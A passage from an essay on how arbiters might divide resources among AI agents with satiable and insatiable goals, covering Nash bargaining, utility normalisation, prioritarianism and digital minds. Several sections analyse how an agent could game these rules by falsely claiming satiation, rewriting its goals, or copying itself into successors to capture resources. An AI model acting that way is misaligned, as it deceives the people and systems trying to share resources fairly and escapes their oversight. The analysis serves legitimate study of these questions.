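With more than two parties, Nash's solution picks the division that gives the largest product of all their gains. If a breakdown would leave A, B and C with nothing, that division is 10 units for A, 100 for B and 890 for C, the same as under the filling rule. This time C's conversion rate has no effect, because raising it multiplies the product by the same number for every division, so an agent can't improve its position by announcing bigger numbers. But the two rules agree here only because A and B want so little. If B wanted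 600 units, the filling rule on the zero-one scale would give it all 600 and leave C with 390, while Nash's solution would give B and C 495 each.

The logarithmic agent gets more from bargaining than from adding utilities at a fixed rate. If it bargains with C and neither gets anything when talks fail, it receives about 163 of 1,000 units, or about 81,000 of a million. Its share still falls as the stock grows, from 16% to 8%, but much more slowly than under addition.

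### Why diminishing returns weaken a bargainer

Suppose D and C are dividing one unit of some resource, and a breakdown leaves both with nothing. C's utility is linear. D's utility is x^a, where a is between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means that D's returns diminish faster. Nash's solution maximises x^a · (1 − x). At the best point a small transfer would add as much to one party's gain, in percentage terms, as it takes from the other's, so a/x = 1/(1 − x), and D gets

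x = a/(1 + a)

If a is 1, D's utility is linear too and D gets half. If a is 1/2, D's utility is the square root of its share and D gets a third. If a is 1/4, D gets a fifth.

Suppose the talks are stuck near an even split, with C demanding 51% and D insisting on 50%. If C gave way, it would get 50% instead of 51%, so it would rather hold out unless the risk of a breakdown were above 1.96%. If D gave way, it would get 49% instead of 50%, but because its utility is the square root of its share, it would hold out only if the risk were below about 1%. D therefore has more reason to give way, and this remains true at each further step until its share falls to a third, where the two are equally willing to hold out.

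Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved the general result in 1981. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates it as the claim that if one bargainer is more risk-averse than another over all possible outcomes, any opponent does better against the more risk-averse one. A more sharply curved utility function represents both greater risk aversion and a faster fall in the value of further resources. The 1981 paper proved the same result for a rival to Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Under that rule, the square-root bargainer gets 38% of the resource.

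An agent may get less of the resource and still get most of what it wants. If A bargains with C alone over the 1,000 units, A gets 10, which is all it could use. D fares worse because it always wants more but gets only a third. Bargaining gives an agent fewer units when its demand for more is low, whether or not it has had enough.

The theorem is less general than its fame suggests. In *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, Volij and Winter (2002) call the finding one of the most frequently quoted in the bargaining literature, and point out that it is odd for attitudes to risk to affect the agreed division, which usually involves no risk. They used Menahem Yaari's theory of choice instead, in which an agent values money linearly and shows caution only in how it treats probabilities. When two cautious agents of this kind divide a sum of money, making one of them more cautious doesn't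 change the split. This suggests that D's disadvantage under Nash's rule is tied to the diminishing value of additional resources, and that caution alone need not put D at a disadvantage. However, Volij and Winter's results change if talks can collapse between offers.

Rausser and Simon found a different weakness. They show that for any bargainer there is another who drives a harder bargain against every opponent, yet is more risk-averse over all gambles except those that include a breakdown or something about as bad. Under Nash's rule, only aversion to gambles with outcomes that bad affects the deal. The coin flips in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests of language models always paid at least half the average prize, so the caution they measured is poor evidence of how a model would fare in a negotiation that could leave it with nothing.

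Caution can even help a bargainer. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied agreements that might leave a party worse off than no agreement at all, and found that a more risk-averse party must get better terms before it will sign. Suppose an agent has 25 units if talks fail, and the deal on offer pays out with 80% probability and otherwise leaves it with nothing. An agent with linear utility needs a promise of just over 31 units to accept, while one with square-root utility needs just over 39. Deals between people and AI systems may well be of this kind, since an AI that reveals its aims to negotiate could end up with less than if it had stayed quiet. Osborne found, in a war of attrition model where the parties lack information about each other, that a bargainer may want to seem more risk-averse than it is.

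### A ten-thousandth of the future

In the draft paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) consider what they call super-beneficiaries, machine minds that could get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. Such minds might run much faster than a brain, live on much less, or enjoy pleasures that don't fade. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. On those figures, the filling rule puts the digital minds ahead of humans from the first unit, however little the humans want. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian, who wants only the largest total of well-being, would let humanity perish once people stopped being useful.

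They then compare three policies:

- Policy A gives all resources to humans.
- Policy B gives all resources to super-beneficiaries.
- Policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

A total utilitarian should regard policy C as about 99.99% as good as policy B, because well-being is roughly proportional to resources when minds can be copied. Even if well-being rose with the square of resources, policy C would still be 99.98% as good. Shulman and Bostrom add that, from an ordinary human point of view, policy C might be at least 90% as desirable as policy A, since digital minds would make the world vastly richer than it is now.

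The claim about humans needs much more support than the claim about the utilitarian. The table treats humanity as a single agent and measures its resources as a multiple, x, of today's. Each entry is the gain from policy C as a percentage of the gain from policy A. For a sense of the scale in the last column, the Sun's total output is roughly 20 trillion times the power people now use.

| How humans value x | Total grows a million times | A hundred million times | 20 trillion times |
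|---|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| log x (no ceiling) | 33% | 50% | 70% |
| 1 − 1/x (has a ceiling) | 99% | 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

With logarithmic utility, policy C reaches 90% only if resources grow by a factor of 10^40. It can get there with less growth only if human wants level off, which seems likely for most personal wants. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* notes that under logarithmic utility, doubling an income of $100,000 is worth the same as doubling one of $100 million, while most people would care far more about the first. For comfort, health and long life, the last row of the table is probably closer to the truth than the middle one.

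But some people also want as much happiness as possible to exist, or as many human descendants as possible, and the same essay points out that wanting power over others is also hard to reconcile with sharing. If a linear wish makes up a fifth of what humans value about policy A, policy C can't be worth more than about 80% of policy A. The 90% figure requires such wishes to make up no more than about a tenth. Someone who wants the galaxies full of humans would count this as a loss, but someone who wants as much happiness as possible would not, because super-beneficiaries would provide that happiness.

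If each side expects an all-or-nothing contest, Shulman and Bostrom's figures imply that both prefer the compromise, policy C, across a wide range of odds. The utilitarian should accept it unless the chance that policy B wins is above 99.99%, and humans should accept it unless their own chance of winning is above 90%. Within that range, humans might still get more than the 0.01% that policy C gives them. Suppose their utility is 1 − 1/x, where x is their resources, total resources will grow a million times, and a breakdown in bargaining would leave humans with what they have today and the digital minds with nothing. Nash's bargaining solution would then give humans 0.1% of the total, which is ten times as much as policy C and a thousand times what they have now.

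Shulman and Bostrom have reservations about basing anyone's share on bargaining. Bargaining gives powerful agents more, which in their view comes "perilously close" to the principle that might makes right. It also offers no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their power. They recommend policy C on several grounds, including the risk that either side's moral view is mistaken.

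Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is keeping such a deal in place. Once digital minds vastly outnumber people and think much faster, an arbiter who still maximised the total would conclude that the humans' 0.01% could do more good elsewhere, and the original reasons for compromise would no longer apply. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They compare this to the support societies already give to groups that are expensive to maintain, such as the elderly, the white rhinoceros and the British Royal Family. They are less sure whether it is acceptable to design minds to consent, since many people would object to genetically engineering children in the same way.

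## Comparing satisfaction between agents when one has no maximum

The filling rule serves A and B before C because the example assigns C only 0.001 utility per unit. If the figure were 1, the rule would give C all 1,000 units, and C's preferences don't determine which figure is right. The efficiency argument for serving satiable agents first therefore depends on a normalisation, a rule for putting different agents' utility functions on a common scale.

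Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) point out in *Fair Utilitarianism* that economists have often avoided the problem by assuming that everyone has the same utility function. That assumption is no use for agents as different as A and C.

### The zero-one scale

The best-known normalisation is the zero-one scale, for which the formula is

score = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

With 1,000 units to share, C scores x/1,000. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) studies the rule that rescales everyone in this way and adds up the results. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining people's preferences could meet a certain set of conditions. Dhillon and Mertens weakened those conditions and found that only this rule satisfied the weaker versions.

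Many defenders of the zero-one scale present it as a matter of fairness. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that anyone who equates well-being with getting what one prefers must accept the scale whether or not it is fair. On this view, two agents at the bottom of their own rankings are equally badly off, since neither has anything it wants. Claiming that one is worse off would mean treating utility as something that exists apart from the satisfaction of preferences. Hausman finds the comparisons this scale produces so implausible that he rejects the idea that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub (1996) replies in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* that Hausman fails to show that the zero-one scale is the only possible one.

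Hausman's scale covers everything an agent has ever conceived of, not just the available options. A person who can imagine great bliss therefore scores lower than an unimaginative person in the same circumstances. Hausman thinks no comparison is possible if an agent's utility has no maximum, because every outcome is then infinitely far from the top.

### How a larger stock changes C's weight

The choice of outcomes that mark the ends of the scale can reverse a decision. Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow an example about five children. Under one plan, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale covers only these two plans, each child scores 1 for the plan they prefer and 0 for the other, so the plan with the extra toys wins by four to one.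 If the scale also includes, for each of the other four children, an outcome in which that child dies, an extra toy adds almost nothing to a child's score, and the plan with the cure wins.

Peitler and Schlag prove that both versions of the scale follow from reasonable axioms. For the version that covers only the available options, one axiom is that removing an option doesn't change the ranking of the rest if everyone is indifferent between the removed option and some gamble over the others. An option therefore affects the ranking of the others only if it extends somebody's scale. Adding a 1,001st unit to the stock gives C a new best outcome but gives A nothing better than what was already available, so only C's scale stretches. C's gain per unit is 0.001 when the stock is 1,000 units and 0.000001 when it is a million, although C's preferences are the same in both cases.

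C loses nothing by this while it shares only with A and B, since it still gets 999,890 of the million units. But it would now need more than 100,000 times A's weight to take A's units, whereas 100 times was enough before. The effect is larger if C shares with the logarithmic agent. When C's rate was fixed at 0.01, that agent received 99 units from any stock. On the zero-one scale, it gets about 144 units of 1,000 and about 72,000 of a million.

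Scarcity has the opposite effect. With only 60 units to share, the best available outcome for both B and C is 60 units. Each unit then adds 1/60 to either score, so B loses its priority over C.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call a scale narrow if the arbiter resets it for each decision, and broad if one scale covers every decision. They write mostly about people who are unsure which moral theory is true, but comparing satisfaction between agents poses a problem of the same form. They show that narrow scales can lead an arbiter to make cyclic choices. Suppose three agents have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and rank three plans in the orders ZYX, XZY and YXZ. When only two plans are available, each agent scores 1 for the one it prefers, so the arbiter follows the larger total weight and picks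 Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. If it treated each unit of a stock as a separate decision, every agent that wanted the unit would score 1 for getting it, and the reason for serving A first would disappear.

A broad scale avoids this, but C's weight then depends on the most that C could ever have. If that amount is vast but finite, C's weight is tiny. If there is no limit, C's gain per unit is one divided by infinity, which is zero, so C would score 0 whether it had a single unit or a whole galaxy.

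A weight of zero is a problem even when C wants only leftovers, because once A and B have their units, the arbiter has no reason to give C the other 890 rather than destroy them. This violates Peitler and Schlag's condition that any acceptable rule must rank one outcome above another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. A tie-break could fix this, but only if the other agents can be fully satisfied. Suppose C shares the 1,000 units with an agent whose utility is 1 − e^(−0.01x). If C's scale ends at 1,000 units, the other agent gets about 230 and C gets 770. If C's scale has no end, the other agent gets everything, because even the last unit adds about half a millionth of a point to its score and nothing to C's.

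### Equal variance

MacAskill and colleagues prefer a different scale, which gives every agent's utility the same variance, a standard measure of how widely values are spread. The formula is

score = (u(x) − average) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. To calculate it, an arbiter needs a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each.

They object that the zero-one scale takes account only of the extremes. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory on which lying is always absolutely wrong. If a theory only divides acts into allowed and forbidden, every allowed act scores one and every forbidden act scores zero, so one lie is as bad by the second theory as the agony of ten billion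 people is by the first. Sophie therefore may not lie to a murderer to save her family, even though she is almost sure that she should.

They also give a geometrical argument for equal variance. An agent that is indifferent between all options has no influence on a decision, so they measure an agent's influence by the distance between its scores and the nearest set of equal scores. With ordinary distance, equal influence requires equal variance. If distance means the largest single difference, the same argument supports the zero-one scale. A separate argument, based on how much a little extra weight would help each agent get its way, also favours equal variance.

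Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the scale can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory involved. For C, the difficulty is the list of outcomes and probabilities.

Suppose every amount from 0 to 1,000 units is equally likely for each agent. One unit is then worth about 1.74 to A, 0.057 to B and 0.0035 to C, so A's advantage over C is about 500 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 on the zero-one scale. A would be fully satisfied by 99% of the possible amounts, so its score hardly varies, and the scale magnifies the small variation. The scale favours satiable agents generally. If all agents have the same chances of receiving each amount, a linear agent with a satiation point gains at least as much per unit, until it is satisfied, as one without, because capping a quantity can't increase its spread.

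The order of priority can change if the agents have different prospects. Suppose A has an even chance of getting nothing or at least 10 units, while C will get between 0 and 10 units, with all amounts equally likely. A unit is then worth 0.2 to A and about 0.35 to C, so C has priority.

If there is no limit to what C might receive, its weight depends on how fast the probabilities of huge amounts fall. Suppose the possible amounts are 2, 4, 8, 16 units and so on. If each amount is a sixteenth as likely as the one before, a unit is worth 1.57 to C. If each is an eighth as likely, a unit is worth 0.80. If each is a quarter as likely, the variance is infinite and C's weight is zero. C's choices could not show an arbiter which set of probabilities to use. MacAskill and colleagues' proof about extra weight assumes that the relevant averages are finite, and an unbounded goal can violate that assumption.

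### Units fixed from outside

An arbiter could instead look for a unit that doesn't depend on the list of outcomes. Fleurbaey and Zuber describe some candidates. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect, as equal for everyone. Other economists use happiness surveys. Both methods assume that perceptions are comparable between individuals, which is doubtful even among humans. For machines, the count of noticeable differences could depend on rounding. If C kept its accounts to a thousandth of a unit and A kept its in whole units, C would notice a thousand times as many differences in the same amount.

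Fleurbaey and Zuber's own proposal divides each agent's utility by the slope of its utility function at a poverty line, so that everyone's function has the same slope there. They intend this to put everyone below the line ahead of everyone above it, and it does so if everyone has diminishing returns. But suppose the line is at 5 units, and a unit is worth 1 to A until it has 10, 1 to B until it has 100, and always 1 to C. Any division that wastes nothing then has the same total score, so giving all 1,000 units to C is as good as satisfying A and B first. If the line is at 50 units, A's slope there is zero, and the formula fails because it divides by zero. The logarithmic agent does a little better. With the line at 5 units, it gets exactly 5 and C gets the rest, however large the stock is.

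| Scale | One unit to A | One unit to B | One unit to C | Best division (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one, stock of 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10, 100, 890 |
| Zero-one, stock of a million | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 10, 100, 999,890 |
| Zero-one, no limit to what C could have | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 10, 100, and the rest to C or to nobody |
| Equal variance, any amount up to 1,000 equally likely | 1.74 | 0.057 | 0.0035 | 10, 100, 890 |
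| Equal slopes at 5 units | 1 | 1 | 1 | Any that wastes nothing |

Felt intensity would be a better unit if anyone could measure it. If agents have feelings, the strength of C's feeling about one more unit is a fact about C, so the arbiter doesn't have to choose it. The allocation would then depend on how strong that feeling is. If A's and B's feelings match their scores in the example, C gets only the leftovers when its feeling per unit is below 0.01. Above 0.01 it also gets B's units, and above 0.1 it gets A's as well.

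*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a forum post, notes that it is notoriously hard to say what makes a pleasure more intense in one mind than in another. A comment under the post suggests that some comparisons are possible in principle. Two identical brains should feel the same pain, and if one were changed to have less sensitive pain neurons, it would probably feel less. Such a comparison would be easier between two versions of one AI system than between two people, if the system feels anything at all. This method would not help compare A and C if they have nothing in common.

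The same comment mentions a measure based on attention, by which a pain is disabling if the sufferer can't turn their attention away from it. Attention is limited, so on this measure even C's feelings would have a ceiling, although C's appetite for resources has no limit. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such a ceiling would hold for all minds, since a larger mind might contain more of a feeling that already takes up all its attention.

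### Should trivially easy wishes count as much as any other?

Shulman and Bostrom note that digital minds could have preferences that are very easy to satisfy. A mind might want only that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a particular red button at least once. On a zero-one scale that covers everything conceivable, the mind that wants fourteen stars scores 1 from the moment it exists, which is more than C scores with 890 units.

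In a fixed group of agents, the mind that wants fourteen stars scores 1 under every division of the 1,000 units, so it doesn't affect how the divisions rank. If pressing the button uses up one unit, that unit adds a full point for the mind that wants it pressed, so the arbiter presses the button before it gives anything to A. With one such mind, C gets one unit less. A thousand of them, each with its own button, would use up all 1,000 units and leave A, B and C with nothing, for a total of 1,000 points instead of 2.89.

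Equal variance can give these wishes even more weight. Suppose the button stays unpressed in only one of every 100,000 possible outcomes. The mind's score then hardly varies, so equalizing variance stretches the difference between pressed and unpressed to about 316 points, compared with about 3.5 points for C's whole range, from nothing to 1,000 units.

Some philosophers would leave such wishes out. They hold that satisfying a preference makes a life better only if the preference is reasonable, which excludes, for example, an obsession with counting blades of grass. Others require the person to endorse the preference, or to feel something when it is satisfied. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably meet these conditions too. Their designers could give them wishes for love, knowledge and achievement, which a virtual world could satisfy with few resources.

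If the aim is to do as much good as possible, it is hard to believe that pressing a button does as much good as everything C could achieve with 1,000 units. If the aim is a fair compromise between parties with equal standing, equal weights are easier to defend because they give each party the same say, and a party whose wish is easy to grant is just lucky. But the arbiter must first decide who counts as a party, which becomes difficult when someone can create thousands of them.

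Shulman and Bostrom make the related objection that scales giving every agent an equal say, including MacAskill and colleagues' proposal, may give a digital thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind, because they depend only on the structure of preferences. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, avoids drawing a line between agents and other things by treating every physical structure as a possible agent and weighting each goal by the probability that the structure has it. A rock should then get a high probability only for being indifferent to everything, so it has no influence. This doesn't clearly solve the problem of the thermostat's weight, because a thermostat reliably serves one simple goal.

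Shulman and Bostrom also object that equal-say scales leave out strength of feeling, which people use as one sign of how much they and others want something. The objection applies only to agents that feel. If A, B and C are all unfeeling optimisers, they have no feelings for the scale to leave out, but it is then less clear why satisfying any of them is good in itself.

A remaining objection is that powerful parties may not accept the result. Suppose only B and C share 1,000 units, and B wants 600. Under the zero-one scale, B gets its 600 first and C gets the remaining 400. If C has an even chance of winning a fight for the whole stock, it can expect 500 units from fighting, so it will refuse the deal unless the fight would destroy more than 200 units.

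### Claiming to be satisfied at 999 units

An agent that always wants more can do better on the zero-one scale by claiming that a limited amount would satisfy it. Suppose C shares 1,000 units with another linear agent, E. If both report their goals honestly, each unit adds 0.001 to either score, and every division is equally good. If E claims that 999 units would satisfy it, each unit up to that point adds 1/999 to its score, which is slightly more than 0.001. The arbiter therefore gives E 999 units and C one. E ends up at most one unit worse off than if it had been honest.

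C can reply by claiming that 998 units would satisfy it, and then C gets 998 and E gets 2. Each has a reason to claim slightly less than the other until both claim that 500 would satisfy them. Each then gets 500, and claiming less would only reduce an agent's own share. Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, studied a general version of this game, in which agents report any utility function without increasing returns and the arbiter applies the zero-one rule. One stable result is the division that a competitive market would produce if everyone had the same income, which is an equal split when there is only one resource. So the outcome can be fair when everyone lies skilfully, but an honest agent among skilful liars gets almost nothing.

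Maximizing the Nash product gives each agent 500 even if only E lies. The arbiter chooses E's share, x, to maximize (x/999) × ((1,000 − x)/1,000). Rescaling E's utility doesn't change which x is best, and E's supposed limit is too high to affect the result.

E can do no better against C with any other lie, as long as a breakdown leaves both agents with nothing and the arbiter can use lotteries. The proof of Nash's result rescales the agents' utilities so that the deal gives each agent 1/2 and no achievable pair adds up to more than 1. Giving everything to C is achievable, so it is worth at most 1 to C on this scale. The Nash deal is therefore worth at least half as much to C as having everything, which means C gets at least 500 units on average, whatever E says.

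An agent can still gain by lying under Nash's rule. If E convinces the arbiter that it would have 400 units after a breakdown, it gets 700. If an agent with square-root utility convinces the arbiter that its utility is linear, it gets half of the stock instead of a third. The forum essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states more generally that any rule that adds up rescaled utilities can be manipulated by lying, unless it simply follows one agent. Economists have designed other kinds of division rule under which lying never helps.

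Agents that can rewrite their goals don't need to lie. In the mergers that Dai described, each system would inspect the other's design, which would expose E's false claim. But E could actually change its goal so that it wanted nothing beyond 999 units. Judged by its old goal, E would give up at most one unit and gain hundreds, and the other system would find that E's new claim was true.

An agent that can copy itself has a better method than claiming a satiation point. In the running example, C gains nothing from such a claim, because it would have to claim fewer than 100 units to get ahead of B, and it already receives 890. But C could replace itself with 99 successors that each want only 10 units to do C's work. Each successor would rank level with A and ahead of B, so together they could take 990 units and leave B with nothing. If C instead made 200 successors that each wanted only 5 units,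 they would outrank A as well and take the whole stock. Nash's rule doesn't prevent this either. With A, B and 99 successors, each of the 101 agents gets about 9.9 units, so B's share falls from 100 to about 9.9.

An arbiter could counter both tricks by using the goals agents had before they knew which rule would apply, and by making successors share their parent's weight. It would need reliable records of each agent's earlier goals and of which agents came from which. Any agent that expected this cut-off would also have a reason to rewrite its goals beforehand.

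## Priority to the worse off: how a concave moral weighting divides resources

On every scale so far, C's last unit counts as much as its first. A prioritarian arbiter gives the later units less weight, because it values a gain in well-being less the better off C already is. The arbiter therefore has a reason to stop giving to C even though C never has enough. How well this protects A and B depends on how strongly the arbiter favours the worse off, and favouring them too strongly causes other problems.

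### The formula and the conditions behind it

A utilitarian scores an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being. A prioritarian first puts each person's well-being, w, through a function g and then adds up the results:

g(w1) + g(w2) + … + g(wN)

The function g must be increasing, so that more well-being is always better, and concave, so that each further unit adds less to the total. The square root is one such function. With it, raising someone's well-being from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the total, while raising someone's from 100 to 101 adds about 0.05.

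The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins with rankings that depend only on how well off people are, whoever they are, and that count it as an improvement when somebody gains and nobody loses. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism both fit this description. Any such ranking that also meets the following three conditions must be prioritarian:

- **Transfer.** Moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if none is lost on the way and the gap between them shrinks. With four people at 10, 2, 25 and 5, for example, it is better to have 7, 5, 25 and 5.
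- **Separability.** The ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on people who are equally well off in both.
- **Continuity.** If one outcome is better than another, small enough changes to everyone's well-being don't reverse the ranking.

Utilitarianism fails the transfer condition, because a transfer leaves the total unchanged. Another rival, leximin, compares the worst-off people in each outcome and considers the next worst-off only to break a tie. It fails continuity and has extreme results. Suppose a group of people have the same serious illness and one of them also gets headaches. Under leximin, preventing the headaches from getting slightly worse takes priority over curing everyone else, however large the group.

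A third rival weights people by rank. It fails separability, because the better option can depend on how well off unaffected people are. Suppose the weights are 3 for the worst off of three people, 2 for the next and 1 for the best off. Able and Baker can have either 50 and 100 or 54 and 90, while Rick, on another planet, is unaffected. If Rick is at 70, the second option scores higher, 392 to 390. If he is at 10, the first scores higher, 230 to 228.

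Parfit explained the prioritarian alternative with an analogy about altitude. People high up a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a badly off person has a strong claim because of their own level, however well off anyone else is.

None of this requires an agent's own returns to diminish, because the concavity is in g, which expresses the arbiter's moral view. If C gets one unit of well-being from each unit of resources and g is the square root, 100 units count for 10 and 400 count for only 20.

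### How linear agents share a stock

To work out actual shares, the arbiter has to choose a particular g. In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson used a formula for measuring inequality that has become a standard choice:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or log w when γ = 1

The priority parameter, γ, sets how strongly the arbiter favours the worse off. When γ is 0, an extra unit of well-being counts the same for everyone, as it does for a utilitarian. If one person has ten times the well-being of another, an extra unit counts about three times as much for the worse-off person when γ is 1/2, ten times as much when γ is 1, and 100 times as much when γ is 2.

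Now suppose several linear agents share a stock, and an agent with x units has a well-being of k·x. One more unit of resources gives it k more well-being, and each unit of well-being counts for (kx)^(−γ). The moral value of giving it the unit is therefore

k · (kx)^(−γ) = k^(1−γ) / x^γ

In the best division this value is the same for every agent, since otherwise the arbiter could do better by moving a unit. So x^γ is proportional to k^(1−γ), and each agent's share is proportional to

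k^((1−γ)/γ)

The size of the stock doesn't appear in this formula, so linear agents keep the same shares however much there is to divide.

The table applies the formula to two agents sharing 1,000 units of resources. The efficient agent gets 1,000 units of well-being from each unit, and the other gets one.

| γ | Efficient agent's share | Efficient agent's well-being | Other agent's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
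| 0 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 99.9% | 999,001 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 90.9% | 909,091 | 91 |
| 1 | 50% | 500,000 | 500 |
| 3/2 | 9.1% | 90,909 | 909 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 30,653 | 969 |
| Without limit | 0.1% | 999 | 999 |

An efficient agent gets more good from each unit of resources, which strengthens its claim, but it is also better off with what it already has, which weakens that claim. The first effect is stronger than the second when γ is below 1 and weaker when γ is above 1.

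### The utility monster and its mirror image

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to a "utility monster", a being that gains enormously more from what others give up than they lose. The top row of the table is a small version of this. Prioritarianism gives the monster's gains less weight as it becomes better off, but a modest priority hardly helps. When γ is 1/2, the other agent still gets only one unit of resources in every thousand, even though a unit of well-being counts 1,000 times as much for that agent as for the monster.

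Derek Parfit doubted the force of Nozick's example because nobody can imagine a life as good as the monster's would have to be. Stroppa, in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, replies that people can still understand the claim that no amount of well-being would justify the sacrifice. Stroppa adds that on some views the monster's life could be quite ordinary if it lasted long enough. Shulman and Bostrom's fast-running digital minds would fit that description.

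The lower rows show the opposite problem. When γ is 2, the agent that can do least with resources gets 97% of them, and the two agents together have about 3% of the well-being they could have had. Priority alone produces this result, since the efficient agent is still about 32 times as well off as the other, and a prioritarian could accept it for that reason. Unlike the filling rule, a γ above 1 serves people with costly illnesses first, but there is no limit to how much an agent can absorb if it is bad enough at turning resources into well-being.

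Both problems can arise in the running example. When k was 1, a plain sum gave C all 1,000 units. With the same k and a γ of 1/2, A gets its 10 units, B gets about 10 and C gets 980. Once γ is above about 0.68, A and B get everything they want. If C were a million times as efficient, γ would have to be above about 0.89 for that to happen. The required value gets closer to 1 as k grows but never reaches it, so with a γ of 1, A and B get everything they want however efficient C is.

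If γ is 2, C can take units from A and B by being inefficient. It starts to take B's when k falls below about 0.00013. If k is a millionth, C gets 987 units, B gets about 10 and A gets 3, yet C's well-being is still less than a thousandth of what A's would be if A were satisfied. This leaves open whether C should count as that badly off just because its goal has no end.

### The unit drops out at γ = 1, but the zero does not

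Under Atkinson's formula, multiplying one agent's utility function by m multiplies that agent's share, relative to the others', by m^((1−γ)/γ). Rescaling leaves the shares unchanged only when γ is 1. Doubling an agent's utility scale doubles its relative share when γ is 1/2, and cuts it by about 30% when γ is 2.

At γ = 1, the arbiter maximises a sum of logarithms, which is the same as maximising a product. The resulting division is the Nash bargaining solution when a breakdown in bargaining leaves everyone at zero, and C's conversion rate does not affect it.

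An arbiter who has given up on finding a common scale might choose γ = 1 just because the division then doesn't depend on one. But a prioritarian is supposed to choose γ by asking how much more a badly off agent's gains matter, and ease of calculation is no reason to think that the answer is 1. Setting γ = 1 also means ignoring how much good a unit does. Two linear agents get 500 units each whether one is twice or a billion times as efficient as the other.

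Prioritarians also need to set a zero point for well-being. The zero point doesn't affect how a plain sum divides resources, but it matters when g is concave, because the moral value of a gain then depends on how well off the agent already is. Suppose two agents with k = 1 share 1,000 units, and γ is 1. If both start at a well-being of zero, each gets 500. If the arbiter decides that one starts at 500 and the other at zero, the first gets 250 and the second gets 750.

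For people, zero well-being might be a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The corresponding point is hard to identify for a system that wants paperclips and has none.

### Priority between groups

The table assumes a fixed pair of agents, but people will also be able to decide which digital minds to create. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's well-being. If g is the square root and the human's well-being is 1, the human counts for 1 and the ten minds together count for 100. By this measure, replacing the human with the ten minds is an improvement, and so is each further replacement until no humans are left.

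Ordinary prioritarianism favours replacing humans however strong a priority it gives the worse off, as long as g gives a happy life more value than no life. Even if well-being above the best human level added no moral value, ten minds at that level would count for more than one human.

Group prioritarianism is a view designed to avoid this. A group prioritarian adds up the well-being within each group and applies g to the totals:

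g(total well-being of humans) + g(total well-being of digital minds)

The digital minds in the example produce 1,000 times as much well-being from the same resources, so the two groups divide resources in the same proportions as the two agents in the table. With a square root, humans get 0.1% and the digital minds get 99.9%. With a logarithm, each group gets half. If the digital minds were 10,000 times as efficient, the square root would leave humans with 0.01%, which is what they get under Shulman and Bostrom's policy C. That agreement is weak support for either figure, because other choices of g give very different answers. For example, with γ at 2, humans would get more than 97%.

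Treating digital minds as one group also removes the advantage of making copies. With γ at 1, an arbiter who counts individuals would give ten billion humans about 1% of the resources if they shared them with a trillion digital minds. An arbiter who counts groups would give humans half, however many digital minds there were. Similarly, C would gain no advantage from replacing itself with 99 successors if the arbiter put them all in one group.

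The result then depends on what counts as a group. The view becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group, and utilitarianism if everyone belongs to the same one. Splitting a group in two also raises the total. Under the square root, one group with a well-being of 1,000 counts for about 32, while two groups with 500 each count for about 45 together. If a little oppression were enough to make left-handed people a separate group, oppressing them would therefore make the world better on this view.

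Group prioritarians can avoid that conclusion by refusing to compare worlds that contain different groups. But then they can't say that oppressing left-handed people makes the world worse, or whether a world with only humans is better or worse than one that humans share with digital minds.

They could also count only groups that explain large differences in well-being, such as humans and digital minds. This rules out dividing people by the first letter of their surname. But in harder cases they have to judge which groups matter partly by whether the resulting division of resources seems right, so an arbiter who used the theory to settle a dispute over resources would already be relying on a view about how to settle it.

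Group prioritarianism also violates separability between individuals. Suppose two people are equally well off, and one is Egyptian. Which of them should get a bar of chocolate may depend on how good life was in ancient Egypt, because ancient Egyptians' lives count toward the Egyptian group's total. Group prioritarians can defend this by pointing to reparations, where past suffering seems to matter.

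The view's treatment of very large groups is harder to defend. An astronomically large group whose members have lives barely worth living can have a higher total well-being than a handful of royals, so the view counts the group as better off. If g is concave enough, adding one more royal with a mediocre life could be better than doubling the well-being of everyone in the large group.

### A ceiling on how much one life can count

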